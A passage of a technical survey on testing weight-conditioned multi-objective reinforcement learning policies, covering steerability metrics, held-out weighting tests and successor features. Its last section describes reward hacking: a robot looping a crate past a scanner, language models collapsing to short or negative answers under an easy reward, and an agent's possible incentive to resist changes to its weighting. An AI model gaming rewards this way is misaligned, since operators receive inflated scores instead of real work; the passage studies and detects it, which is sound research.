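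To calculate sparsity for N return vectors, the tester sorts the values on each objective, squares the differences between neighbours, adds up the squares and divides by N − 1. Papers treat a low figure as good because users then have finely spaced options. But sparsity is also low when all the outcomes are nearly the same, which is why the faint robot has by far the lowest figure in the table. With only one outcome, the formula divides zero by zero. Liu and colleagues report "N/A" in that case, while *LEMUR* (2026) notes that a front with a single solution gets a low and apparently favourable value. Sparsity can also make a better front look worse. In tests by Ambadkar and colleagues on the two-objective Ant, D3PO had nearly five times the hypervolume of C-MORL, but its sparsity was almost six times higher.

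Papers calculate expected utility in two ways:

ideal chooser: average over w of max over v in F of w · v

policy's own choice: average over w of w · v(w)

Here F is the set of returns that the policy produced at any weighting, and v(w) is the return it produced when given w. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the first formula, and Bonin and colleagues use the second. The reversed robot gets the maximum score if an ideal chooser matches its outcomes to the right weightings, but its actual users get 2.3.

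*C-MORL* (2024) uses both formulas in the same table, the first for stored sets of policies and the second for conditioned policies. This is reasonable because someone using a stored set would run the policy with the highest score. The paper's hypervolume figures make conditioned policies look better because they exclude dominated outcomes. On a three-objective Ant task, the conditioned policy Q-Pensieve produced outcomes off the Pareto front for most of the weightings tested, and hypervolume does not show this.

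Even the second formula can give a policy too high a score. The constant robot ignores its input but still gets 78 per cent of the best possible utility, because B is a decent compromise at every weighting. Averaging also hides which operators lose out. When the weight on crates is 0, the constant robot earns 6 and the correct one earns 10, so an operator who only wants charge loses 40 per cent of the possible utility.

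Cosine similarity measures the angle between the weighting and the return vector: w · v / (‖w‖‖v‖). The paper on PreCo used it to measure controllability. Cosine similarity penalizes the reversed robot, but it assumes that the best return points in the same direction as the weighting, which is often false. With a weight of 0.25 on crates, D has a similarity of 0.98 and C only 0.95, although C has the higher weighted score (7.5 against 6.25). A robot that earned a tenth of B's returns would have the same similarity as B. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that the measure has no sign, so a tester cannot tell which objective the return favours too much.

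They propose using rank correlation for each objective separately. The tester ranks the weightings by their weight on objective d, ranks the resulting returns on that objective, and calculates Spearman's coefficient:

ρ_d = cov( R(W_d), R(V_d) ) / ( σ_R(W_d) σ_R(V_d) )

R stands for ranks, with ties sharing their average rank. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with its weight, and −1 means that it always falls, which identifies the reversed robot. Rank correlation measures the direction of the response but ignores its size, so the faint robot scores 1.00. The correct robot scores 0.95 because A and C each serve two settings and produce ties.

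### One agent that sees the weighting and two that don't

To test the standard measures of steerability, de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared a conditioned agent with two that could not be steered. The conditioned agent used multi-objective PPO. The second agent used the same algorithm without the weighting as an input, and the third used ordinary PPO with a single reward. Any useful measure should separate the conditioned agent from the other two.

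The experiments used three games. In Tetris, the objectives were clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In a multiplayer version of Snake, the objectives were eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding collisions. The third game was a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Its objectives were gaining experience, destroying towers and staying alive. For each game, 30 agents of each kind were trained and the best runs were selected. The conditioned agent was tested at 30 evenly spaced weightings.

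| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| MOBA | Multi-objective, no input | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| MOBA | Conditioned | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Multi-objective, no input | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
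| Snake | Conditioned | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Multi-objective, no input | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Conditioned | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

The conditioned agent came first in only four of the twelve comparisons and tied in one. It scored worse than the others on sparsity in every game, because its more varied outcomes counted against it.

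Ordinary PPO had the higher expected utility in the MOBA because it played better, so the result does not show that the metric is wrong. On these figures, the average user would have been better off with an agent that ignored their weighting. PPO came out ahead even though the paper uses the ideal-chooser formula, which favours the conditioned agent. The paper also uses unnormalized returns, so objectives with large rewards influence the result most. A tester cannot use expected utility to determine whether the agent responds to its input, which is a separate question from how well it plays.

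The rank correlations for the conditioned agent answer that question, and they differ greatly between objectives:

| Game | Objective | Size of reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clear several lines | up to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| MOBA | Gain experience | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Stay alive | −1 per death | 0.52 |
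| MOBA | Destroy towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | −1 per collision | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eat remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |

In Snake, the agent responds strongly to the weight on collisions and in the wrong direction to the weight on remains. These responses largely cancel out in the average of the three correlations, which is about 0.05 and would by itself imply no response. The paper suggests that the reward design may be at fault. One possible cause is that eating remains earns a tenth as much as eating food, so raising its weight mostly weakens the other two rewards and leaves the agent with little to learn from.

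The near-zero correlation for towers may be harmless. A tower is worth so much that even a small weight could make the agent destroy as many as it can, and several objectives in the study did level off beyond a certain weight. The correlations alone can't show whether this explains the result for towers. Their significance tests also cover only variation across the 30 weightings, so they don't show whether a newly trained agent would behave the same way.

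### High scores with little steering

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 resource-allocation problems with two to five objectives, includes a similar measure called the *ordering score*. The agent acts as a city planner, dividing resources such as water and labour among competing demands. The score measures how consistently the return on an objective rises as its weight increases from 0 to 1. It is a rank correlation, rescaled so that 0 means perfectly reversed order, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect order, then averaged over objectives.

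The ordering score improves on the usual calculation by comparing the sequence of returns with the same returns in sorted order. It doesn't penalize flat stretches, so the correct warehouse robot would score 1. But the faint robot would also score 1, and averaging over objectives has the same drawback as in Snake.

The ordering score and hypervolume disagreed most on the largest problems, which have 100 demands and 100 resources. On one of them, a graph neural network, which is designed to process connections between items, reached a hypervolume of 33.7 million and an ordering score of 0.54. An ordinary network reached only 7.9 million but had an ordering score of 0.82. A score of 0.54 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.08, so the graph network hardly followed the weighting, even though it did better on hypervolume, the field's preferred measure.

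The opposite also happened on a problem with sparse rewards. Envelope Q-learning changed its behaviour in the right order, with an ordering score of 0.92, but performed badly throughout, achieving under 7 per cent of the possible hypervolume.

Jiang and colleagues also report the proportion of a policy's outcomes that are not dominated by any of its other outcomes. On one five-objective problem, the hypernetwork method of Liu and colleagues achieved 99 per cent of the possible hypervolume and an ordering score of 0.98, but only 22 per cent of its outcomes were undominated. Most users would therefore have done better on at least one objective, and no worse on the others, by entering a different weighting from the one they meant. This measure also misses some failures, since the constant and reversed robots would both score 100 per cent.

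### When a correct policy fails a monotonicity test

Rank correlation assumes that the return on an objective should never fall when its weight rises. With two objectives and a weighted sum, a short proof supports this. Suppose v is the best return at weighting w, and v′ is the best at w′. Then w · v ≥ w · v′ and w′ · v′ ≥ w′ · v. Adding these gives

(w′ − w) · (v′ − v) ≥ 0

If the weight on crates goes up, the weight on charge goes down by the same amount, so the change in crates must be at least as large as the change in charge. Crates could then fall only if charge fell at least as much, which would mean the old policy was better on both objectives.

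With three objectives the inequality still holds, but it only restricts the total. Suppose the robot is also rewarded for being quiet, and can choose between P, which earns (6, 0, 6), and Q, which earns (4, 8, 0). At weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), P is best, scoring 5.4 against 2.0. At (0.4, 0.6, 0), Q is best, scoring 6.4 against 2.4. The robot correctly delivers fewer crates even though the weight on crates has risen, because the weight on charge has risen much more and quiet no longer counts.

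A test that spreads weightings evenly over three objectives, as in the game experiments, mixes many such cases into each correlation. Raising one weight while keeping the others in a fixed ratio avoids this, because the others then act as a single combined objective and the two-objective proof applies. The ordering score sets the remaining weights at random, which is fine if their ratio stays the same throughout each sweep. If the ratio changes from step to step, a correct policy can get a lower score.

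### A testing procedure

The first test is a sweep of this kind for each objective, including the single-objective weightings at the ends. The tester should run many episodes at each setting, from the same starting positions, and plot the average return on every objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* warns against replacing these runs with the critic's estimates, because the estimates can be noisy or biased.

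Tests cover the possible weightings more sparsely as the number of objectives grows. *C-MORL* tests two-objective tasks at intervals of 0.01, which gives 101 weightings, but uses intervals of 0.5 for nine objectives. That gives only 45 weightings, none of which gives weight to more than two objectives. Sweeps from a balanced starting point would cover some of the missing weightings with little extra computation.

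Next, the tester shuffles the weightings, giving the policy one drawn at random from the test set but scoring its behaviour with the original. If the policy uses its input properly, the average score should drop. In the warehouse, the correct robot's score drops from 8.3 to 5.3, the constant robot's stays at 6.5, and the reversed robot's rises from 2.3 to 5.3. The faint robot's score drops by only 0.05, so this test detects the failure that rank correlation misses.

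The average drop over many shuffles has a simple formula:

average of w · v(w) − (average w) · (average v(w)) = Σᵢ cov(wᵢ, vᵢ)

Each objective therefore contributes the covariance between its weight and its return. For the correct robot, crates and charge contribute 1.5 each. Covariances depend on the units of the rewards, so they are most useful for comparing policies on the same task.

The third test changes the weighting partway through an episode. In a Tetris example from de las Heras Molins and colleagues, dropping pieces and clearing lines had equal weight for the first 500 steps, then rotating pieces had all the weight for the next 500. The agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory layer. This was a single illustrative episode. A fuller test would repeat the switch at different times and compare the agent with one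 that starts from the same position under the new weighting, with no memory of the old one. A fresh episode would be an unfair comparison because the agent may be unable to undo what it did under the old weighting. For example, a robot cannot save battery charge it has already used.

The fourth test compares the policy with specialists at several weightings. One specialist trained on the average weighting is especially useful, because a weighted sum is linear and the best policy for the average weighting is therefore also the best single policy for the whole range. It sets a floor that a conditioned policy should beat:

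share of possible gain = (policy's own utility − best fixed policy's utility) / (specialists' utility − best fixed policy's utility)

In the warehouse, the floor is 6.5 and the ceiling is 8.3. The constant robot's score looked respectable at 78 per cent of the ceiling, but it is zero on a scale that runs from the floor to the ceiling. On the same scale, the faint robot scores 2 per cent and the reversed robot scores far below zero.

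The tester should report the sweep curve, rank correlation, covariance and range of returns separately for each objective. Repeating the tests on several independently trained policies would show whether the results depend on a lucky training run.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Several different problems look the same in a sweep, and the other tests help to separate them.

| Test result | Likely cause | Remedy |
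|---|---|---|
| Behaviour hardly changes, but specialists differ | Conflicting signals cancelled out in training, or the policy collapsed early | Clip each objective before weighting, penalize similar behaviour, or keep exploration going for longer |
| Good scores near some weightings and large losses elsewhere | Training covered a narrow range of weightings | Train across the full range, and mix any relabelled weightings with the requested ones |
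| A return falls as its weight rises, with the other weights in a fixed ratio | Badly scaled or badly defined rewards, or too little training on that objective | Train a specialist on that objective alone, then fix the reward or extend training |
| All specialists earn the same returns | One policy is best everywhere | Use that policy, or check whether one reward swamps the rest |
| Behaviour is flat over part of the range, and specialists there agree | The same policy really is best across that range | Leave it alone and tell users where the steps are |
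| An ideal chooser gets much more than the policy's own users | The policy has good behaviours but plays them at the wrong weightings | Add a lookup table from requested weightings to the inputs that work best |

A policy that behaves the same way under every weighting may have collapsed, or that behaviour may be the best available for all of them. Only comparison with the specialists can distinguish these cases, so a designer who skips them to save compute could end up trying to fix a sound policy.

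When training causes the problem, one fix may not be enough. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the policy collapsed on Humanoid when they removed the penalty on similar behaviour, and also when they kept the penalty but went back to weighting the objectives before clipping.

Narrow training is also easy to miss if the tester only counts distinct behaviours. Bonin and colleagues tried one such count, called effective coverage. They calculated the share of weightings for which each outcome is best, then took the exponential of the entropy of those shares. In the warehouse, effective coverage is 2.99 for each of the correct, reversed and faint robots, and 1 for the constant one. In their experiments, its correlation with the effect of relabelling on performance was only 0.40, compared with −0.73 for the share of poorly served weightings.

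A reversed objective needs the most care. If a specialist trained only on eating remains also eats few of them, the reward or the training is at fault, and changing how the network receives its weighting won't help. If the specialist does well, the conditioned policy has failed to learn a behavior that can be learned, and the designer should check how often training gave that objective most of the weight. In Snake, the remains available to one snake depend on how often the others die, so the specialist should face the same opponents as the conditioned agent.

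## Testing weightings the policy was not trained on

The tests so far use weightings that could have appeared in training. Users may ask for other weightings, and "generalization" to these can mean at least four things. Suppose the warehouse robot trained with weights on crates from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8.

- A weight of 0.5 lies between trained weightings, so the robot has to interpolate.
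- A weight of 0.95 lies outside the trained range, so the robot has to extrapolate, perhaps to behaviour that training never rewarded.
- A request to be quiet adds a new objective. The network may have no input for its weight, and the critic has never predicted noise.
- A warehouse with steep ramps is a new environment. The weights mean what they did before, but the trade-offs differ, so a familiar weighting may call for unfamiliar behaviour.

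A robot can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so good behaviour at a weighting of 0.5 is not evidence that it can handle ramps.

### Why a nearby policy loses little

Interpolation is the easiest case in theory. For a fixed policy with return vector v, the score w · v is a straight line in the weighting. The best achievable score is the highest of these lines at each point:

V\*(w) = max over policies of w · v

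The maximum of several straight lines is convex and made of straight pieces. In the warehouse, V\* follows C's line up to a crate weight of 4/11, B's line up to 2/3 and A's line after that. The best behaviour changes abruptly at those two weights, but the best score changes continuously. If the robot keeps using B at a weight of 0.70, where A is best, it scores 6.7 instead of 7.0.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let v be the best return at a trained weighting w₀, and v\* the best at a new weighting w. The loss from reusing the old policy is

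w · (v\* − v) = (w − w₀) · (v\* − v) + w₀ · (v\* − v)

The last term cannot be positive because v is best at w₀, so the loss is at most (w − w₀) · (v\* − v). This bound shrinks as the two weightings get closer.

Because V\* is convex, it also never rises above the straight line joining its values at two trained weightings. The best scores at 0.3 and 0.7 are both 7, so no policy can score more than 7 at 0.5, where the true best is 6.5. If one policy is best at both ends of an interval, it is best everywhere in between, so a test inside that interval only checks that the agent keeps behaving the same way.

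Outside the trained range there is no such ceiling. A robot trained only on weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would find B best throughout that range. At a weight of 1, B still scores a respectable 7, but A scores 10, which can't be inferred from the scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

These ceilings depend on combining the objectives with a weighted sum. Under the Tchebycheff rule, V\* need not be convex, though reusing a policy from a nearby weighting still loses little because each policy's score changes gradually with the weights. More importantly, the ceilings apply only to reusing a known policy, and a neural network given a new weighting may produce behaviour unlike any it learned in training.

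### Reusing learned policies under a new weighting

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to reuse old policies that comes with a guarantee. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of known features, r = φ · w. With several objectives, φ can simply be the reward vector. The method then works as follows:

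1. For each learned policy πᵢ, train a critic to predict the discounted total of every feature after taking action a in state s. These totals are the *successor features*, ψᵢ(s, a).
2. When a new weighting w arrives, compute ψᵢ(s, a) · w. This is the value of the action under the new weighting if the agent follows πᵢ afterwards, and it requires no new experience.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest such value across all the stored policies.

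Step 3 is *generalized policy improvement*. If the predictions are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy, and it can do better because it may draw on different policies in different states.

Suppose the robot has learned only A, which earns (10, 0), and C, which earns (0, 10). At equal weights, following either for a whole shift scores 5, while the unlearned B would score 6.5. Generalized policy improvement can sometimes beat both learned policies by switching between them during a shift. Assume that the seven nearest crates use four units of charge in total and the three farthest use two units each. If actions are small motor commands, the robot in effect chooses at each moment between continuing with A and parking with C. With a weight of 0.6 on crates, it delivers six crates and then parks, because continuing with A would include trips to the far shelves,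 which use more charge. It scores 6.2, compared with 6.0 for A, 4.0 for C and 6.6 for B.

If each action were a whole delivery, the same rule would find B, because the robot could compare "one more crate, then park" with parking now and would stop after the seventh crate. The method only looks for improvements one action away from an old policy, so its success depends on how much one action can accomplish.

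Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss compared with the best policy for the new weighting:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × distance to the nearest trained weighting + ε )

Here φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the value predictions. The distance appears because changing the weights changes the reward at each step by at most φ_max times the distance between the old and new weights. The factor of two allows for both a drop in the old policy's score and a rise in the best possible score.

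The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 1 and a distance of 0.1, it allows a loss of 20 on a task where no policy can earn more than 100. It is even more sensitive to prediction errors, since an error of 0.1 in the values, a thousandth of the largest possible return, adds another 20 to the allowed loss. Training on more weightings therefore improves the guarantee only if the critic is very accurate.

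In one experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four of twelve target positions, and its performance on the other eight improved as it learned. The bound does not explain this success. Each target had its own entry in the weighting, so the weightings for any two targets were √2 apart, however close the targets were in space. At that distance, the bound exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies. The features also included the arm's distance from all twelve targets, so the agent had measured the test objectives throughout training but never pursued them. An objective that these features cannot express would be a harder test.

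### Choosing which weightings to train

If the loss depends on where the trained weightings lie, a designer can do better than choosing them at random. In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) concentrate on the single-objective weightings and on *corner weights*, the weightings at which the best known policy changes.

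Diederik Roijers proved earlier that the largest loss always occurs at a corner weight. This is because, within the region where one known policy is the best available, that policy's score is linear in the weights. The gap between V\* and that score is therefore convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the region.

In the warehouse, training at weights of 0 and 1 produces C and A, which tie at 0.5. Training at 0.5 finds B, which creates two new corners, at 4/11 and 2/3. Training at those weights finds nothing better, so A, B and C include a best policy for every weighted sum, and the search can stop after five weightings.

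With more objectives there can be many corners, and the algorithm needs an order in which to visit them. Alegre and colleagues choose the corner with the largest gain from generalized policy improvement:

next weighting = argmax over corners of ( score of the combined policy − score of the best single policy )

This gain is a conservative estimate because the combined policy can already achieve it. If training finds an optimal policy at each weighting, the algorithm finds a full convex coverage set in a finite number of rounds. If each policy is within ε of optimal, the loss at every weighting is at most ε.

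One test of the algorithm used Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades the value of treasure against time, with only 4,000 training steps per round. The algorithm quickly reached a maximum loss near zero. Envelope Q-learning, which trains on random weightings, varied much more between runs and never did as well. Another method that also selected its weightings settled on a suboptimal set of policies, because it kept adding half-trained policies and then chose poor weightings to train on next.

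For larger problems, one conditioned network Q(s, a, w) replaces the separate policies, and the agent acts by

a\* = argmax over a of max over w′ in M of Q(s, a, w′) · w

where M is the set of trained weightings. The network only ever receives an input from M, and the user's new weighting w serves to score the answers. This avoids asking the network to extrapolate to an unfamiliar input, though the agent remains limited to what it can build from behaviours learned at trained weightings.

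### Removing weightings from the training data

In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran one of the clearest tests of held-out weightings. They sorted the runs in each of the D4MORL logs by the weight on the first objective, then made two reduced versions of each log. The "shattered" version tests interpolation by removing 30 per cent of the runs across three gaps. The "narrow" version tests extrapolation by removing 15 per cent from each end, so it loses the same amount of data.

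Their method plans with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The result is a short sequence of future states suited to the requested weighting, and another network works out the action that leads to the next state. Left to itself, the planner answered unfamiliar weightings with the closest behaviour in the log. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained an additional network, the slider, to estimate how the planner's noise prediction ε changes with the weighting:

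slope(w) = [ ε(w + Δ) − ε(w − Δ) ] / 2Δ

For a weighting missing from the log, the system starts from the nearest logged one and gradually adds the slope times the remaining distance. This assumes that behaviour keeps changing in the same direction, which is plausible for a runner that speeds up smoothly but not for the warehouse. If the log covered only weights from 0.4 to 0.6, every good run would play B and the slope would be zero, so the system would add nothing for weights outside that range.

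To measure how far off the policy was, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the complete expert data to predict the best return vector for each weighting. *Return deviation* compares this prediction with the policy's actual returns at the missing weightings, and lower is better. The table gives return deviation for the expert data, alongside the two versions of PEDA.

| Task | Gaps: PEDA, transformer | Gaps: PEDA, simpler network | Gaps: MODULI | Ends: PEDA, transformer | Ends: PEDA, simpler network | Ends: MODULI |
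|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 710 | 160 | 140 | 980 | 370 | 250 |
| Cheetah | 180 | 100 | 70 | 430 | 290 | 170 |
| Hopper | 1,420 | 1,100 | 220 | 4,240 | 1,370 | 2,420 |
| Swimmer | 38 | 16 | 6 | 38 | 39 | 10 |
| Walker | 860 | 650 | 150 | 1,070 | 1,450 | 280 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 2,480 | 2,240 | 2,380 |

MODULI had the smallest deviation in all six tasks when the log had gaps in its range of weightings, on both the expert and amateur data. When the log lacked the ends of the range instead, MODULI's deviation rose on every task and was eleven times larger on the two-objective Hopper. PEDA's simpler network beat MODULI in four of the twelve tests with missing ends across the two datasets.

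Hypervolume would not have shown most of this. On the two-objective Hopper, MODULI's hypervolume was 20.7 million with gaps and 20.4 million with the ends missing, a fall of just over 1 per cent. With the ends missing, MODULI also had a larger hypervolume than the simpler network, even though its results were much further from the requested trade-offs.

The scale of return deviation is uncertain because the published formula squares the distance between the two return vectors, but the reported figures look more like plain distances. On Hopper's amateur data with the ends missing, an imitation method that Yuan and colleagues describe as collapsed has a deviation of 5,220. If that were a squared distance, the method would be only 72 away from the target, which is small for a task where good policies earn thousands on each objective. The measure also depends on the predictor's accuracy and penalizes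 a policy for beating the prediction. It is good enough to compare methods on one task, but not to compare tasks with different reward scales.

### When an "unseen" weighting is barely new

Many claims of generalization come from tests in which no range of weightings was held out of training. Yang and colleagues evaluate envelope Q-learning on what they call "unseen preferences", but they also draw random weightings from the entire range during training. With two objectives and 10,000 uniform draws, a random test weight is typically about 0.00005 from the nearest trained weight, so the policy has already trained on almost the same weighting. With many objectives, random draws are farther apart, so the same procedure is a stronger test of generalization.

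There seems to be no published count of how many papers claim generalization after sampling the whole range of weightings in training. It is an easy mistake to make, since Bonin and colleagues list uniform sampling over all weightings as one of the field's main training schemes. They also list sampling near directions where the policy is already competent and choosing a set of weightings, as Alegre and colleagues do.

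*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports "zero-shot preference generalization" in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and a second objective penalizes switching direction. Behaviour changes smoothly as the weight moves from 0 to 1. This is good evidence of steerability, but it tests generalization only if part of that range was left out of training.

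In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a finite set of weightings and claim that it generalizes to unseen ones. A finite set leaves gaps to test, but if it includes all the single-objective weightings, every other weighting is a mixture of trained ones, and the test can only measure interpolation. Zhu and colleagues approached this more deliberately with D4MORL, which includes logs concentrated near equal weights so that others can test the rest of the range.

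### New objectives and new environments

A policy that reads its objectives as text can at least accept a new one as input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a language model to balance harmlessness and helpfulness, then prompts it to balance humour and helpfulness. It also runs the test with the two pairs swapped. In each case, it compares the trained model with the original model given the same prompts, and with a model trained on the new pair.

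Both comparisons are necessary. The original model already has a concept of humour, so the training only helped if the trained model outperforms it. The gap between the trained model and the specialist then measures how much performance is lost by not training on humour. Even so, the task is only half new, because helpfulness appears in both pairs.

The most extensive evidence on new environments comes from Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They tested eight algorithms on six families of tasks, changing features such as gravity, friction or maze layout after every training episode. In the tasks where physics varied, the agent had to infer the settings from its last few states and actions.

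The measure rescales every objective, then divides the agent's hypervolume in each environment by that of the best known front. A score of 1 means the agent matches the best known front. The table shows the best algorithm's score in each family, averaged over the middle half of the results.

| Task family | Best score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Lava maze | 0.37 |
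| Cheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

The conditioned network of Alegre and colleagues came first in the lunar lander and Mario tasks, and a method that trains a population of policies came first in the other four. Even the winning methods could perform poorly. In one lava maze, the best general agent wandered at random and sometimes passed over the goals, while a specialist took direct routes to them.

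Most of these low scores come from environments inside the training range, often at its edges. They show that the agents struggled to learn many environments at once, which is a more basic problem than failing in a new one. The exception is a Mario stage that Teoh and colleagues kept out of training because it looked like a combination of three others. The agents' scores there were negligible, which Teoh and colleagues take as a sign that the agents had memorized the trained stages. But the best overall score was only 0.07, so the agents had little skill to transfer.

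The best weighting can also change with the environment, so an operator who moves a robot to a new site should expect to adjust it again. In the Hopper tests, one agent moved forward best on normal ground with a high weight on speed, which made it lean into its stride. On a slippery floor, it did better with more weight on keeping its body high, because leaning made it slip. Teoh and colleagues found the best weighting for each environment by trying many, always with the goal of moving forward.

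### Designing a held-out test

A fair test should exclude a whole region of weightings from every part of training that uses a weighting. Even if every episode's weighting lies outside the region, relabeling steps in the replay buffer can introduce weightings from inside it. So can the envelope update when it searches over random weightings, or a penalty that compares each weighting with a noisy copy. Tuning the method on the held-out weightings also makes the test unfair.

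The region's location matters as much as its width. The table compares three choices of region for the warehouse and shows what the robot would score by reusing its best behaviour from the nearest trained weighting.

| Weights on crates left out | Test weight | Score from nearest trained weighting | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.69 | 6.69 | 6.9 |
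| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The narrow gap tests almost nothing, because B is the best behaviour throughout it and on both sides. The gap from 0.60 to 0.80 contains a switch from B to A, but a robot that gets the switch wrong loses only 3 per cent, which noise between training runs could easily hide. The widest gap is the only one where the best behaviour was never the best in training. On a real task, the tester can find such regions by training a few specialists and looking for where their returns differ sharply.

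The nearest trained weighting also provides a useful baseline. The tester runs the policy with that weighting as its input, scores the result under the held-out one, and calculates

share recovered = (held-out score − nearest-weighting score) / (specialist's score − nearest-weighting score)

A policy that scores zero has gained nothing from receiving the new weighting. The specialist must train on the held-out weighting. With a weighted sum, the tester can instead use the straight line between the best scores on either side as a rough ceiling. If the denominator is close to zero, the share is meaningless and the tester should choose a different region. Generalized policy improvement over the trained weightings is a more demanding baseline if the policy has a suitable critic.

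Leaving out a region of weightings also reduces the amount of training data, and either change could hurt performance. To separate the two effects, a control can drop the same number of runs at random from across the whole range. Repeating the test with several gap widths shows how quickly performance falls with distance from the training weightings.

The tester should report the average score over the region, the largest loss, and the share of weightings on which the policy does poorly, using a policy trained on the full range as the baseline. The report should also include the return vectors, because a small loss in score may accompany a large change in behaviour. For example, seven crates and six units of charge can have about the same weighted score as ten crates and a flat battery, but an operator would notice the difference.

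## When agents exploit the rewards or influence their own weighting

A policy can pass every test described so far and still fail its user, because those tests rely on accurate reward measurements and on the agent being unable to affect its own weighting. An agent may find a way to collect a reward without doing the work that the reward is meant to represent. It may also have a reason to stop its user from changing the weights.

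### How an extreme weighting exposes a bad reward

Suppose the warehouse counts a delivery each time a scanner at the dock reads a crate. Under policy E, a robot carries one crate back and forth past the scanner until its battery is flat, registering 12 deliveries although only one crate has arrived. E's measured return is (12, 0), while A, B and C still earn (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10).

At equal weights, B scores 6.5 and E scores 6, so the robot behaves well. Once the weight on crates passes 6/11 (about 0.55), E scores highest. The usual measures would not reveal the problem, because measured deliveries rise with that weight and E increases the hypervolume from 63 to 65. To detect it, the tester needs a separate count of the crates, plotted against the weight alongside the scanner's count.

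This is reward over-optimization, in which training raises a measured reward past the point where it tracks what the designer wanted, so the real outcome gets worse as the score improves. A single-objective weighting is the most exposed because losses on the other objectives don't count. A balanced weighting protects the user only if the exploit loses enough reward on the other objectives. If the exploit registered 20 deliveries, E would be best whenever the weight on crates was above one third, and B would never be best.

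Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, measured how much weight an exploitable reward needs before it takes over. They trained language models on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for correct answers and one that was easier to earn. In one setting, the easier reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). In the other, it went to any negative final answer, imitating a faulty grader, although only about 5 per cent of the true answers were negative. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

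| Training reward | 1.7B model, short answers | 1.7B model, negative answers | 4B model, short answers | 4B model, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48 | 48 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 easy reward | 20 | 4 | 21 | 62 |
| Equal weights | 14 | 3 | 22 | 4 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 14 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Easy reward only for correct answers | 45 | 49 | 58 | 63 |

A weight of 0.1 on the easy reward was harmless in only one of the four settings. With the short-answer reward, the 4B model's responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, leaving only a guess at the answer. When the smaller model was rewarded for negative answers, nearly all its answers became negative at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights only delayed this change.

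Part of the reason is that correct answers are hard to produce. In a simplified version of the paper's model, one strategy always earns the easy reward, while the other attempts the problem and succeeds with probability ρ. With weight w on correctness, the attempt earns ρw on average and the easy strategy earns 1 − w, so attempting the problem is better only if

w > 1 / (1 + ρ)

A weight of 0.53 is enough for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, but even 0.9 is too low for one that it solves 10% of the time.

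The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes this worse. It samples several answers to each problem and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's spread. If none of eight answers is correct and only one is short, the short answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5. Although GRPO divides by the spread after the rewards are weighted and summed, the division scales some problems up more than others, and it does so most where only the lightly weighted reward varies.

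Neither argument explains why the 4B model resisted the reward for negative answers at a weight of 0.1. Greater initial skill doesn't explain it either, because the 4B model solved fewer problems than the smaller model at the start (8 per cent against 14).

Each of these models was trained on one fixed weighting, so none is a value-conditioned policy. No published work seems to measure reward gaming across the weightings of a single conditioned policy. Hwang and colleagues' household robot, which searched less when safety had priority, shows a related but milder problem. The negative correlation found in Snake might be another example, but nobody has shown that the agent was exploiting a reward.

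Designers can look for exploitable rewards before they train a conditioned policy. Li and colleagues trained a model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measured how far it had drifted from the original. The easy rewards moved it between 2.8 and 23 times as far per token as correctness did. They measured drift on the trained model's outputs because the original model almost never produces the exploit. When they used the original model's outputs instead, brevity looked safer than correctness on the 4B model. A large drift is a good reason to read the outputs before letting users put all the weight on that reward, though a small drift does not prove that a reward is sound.

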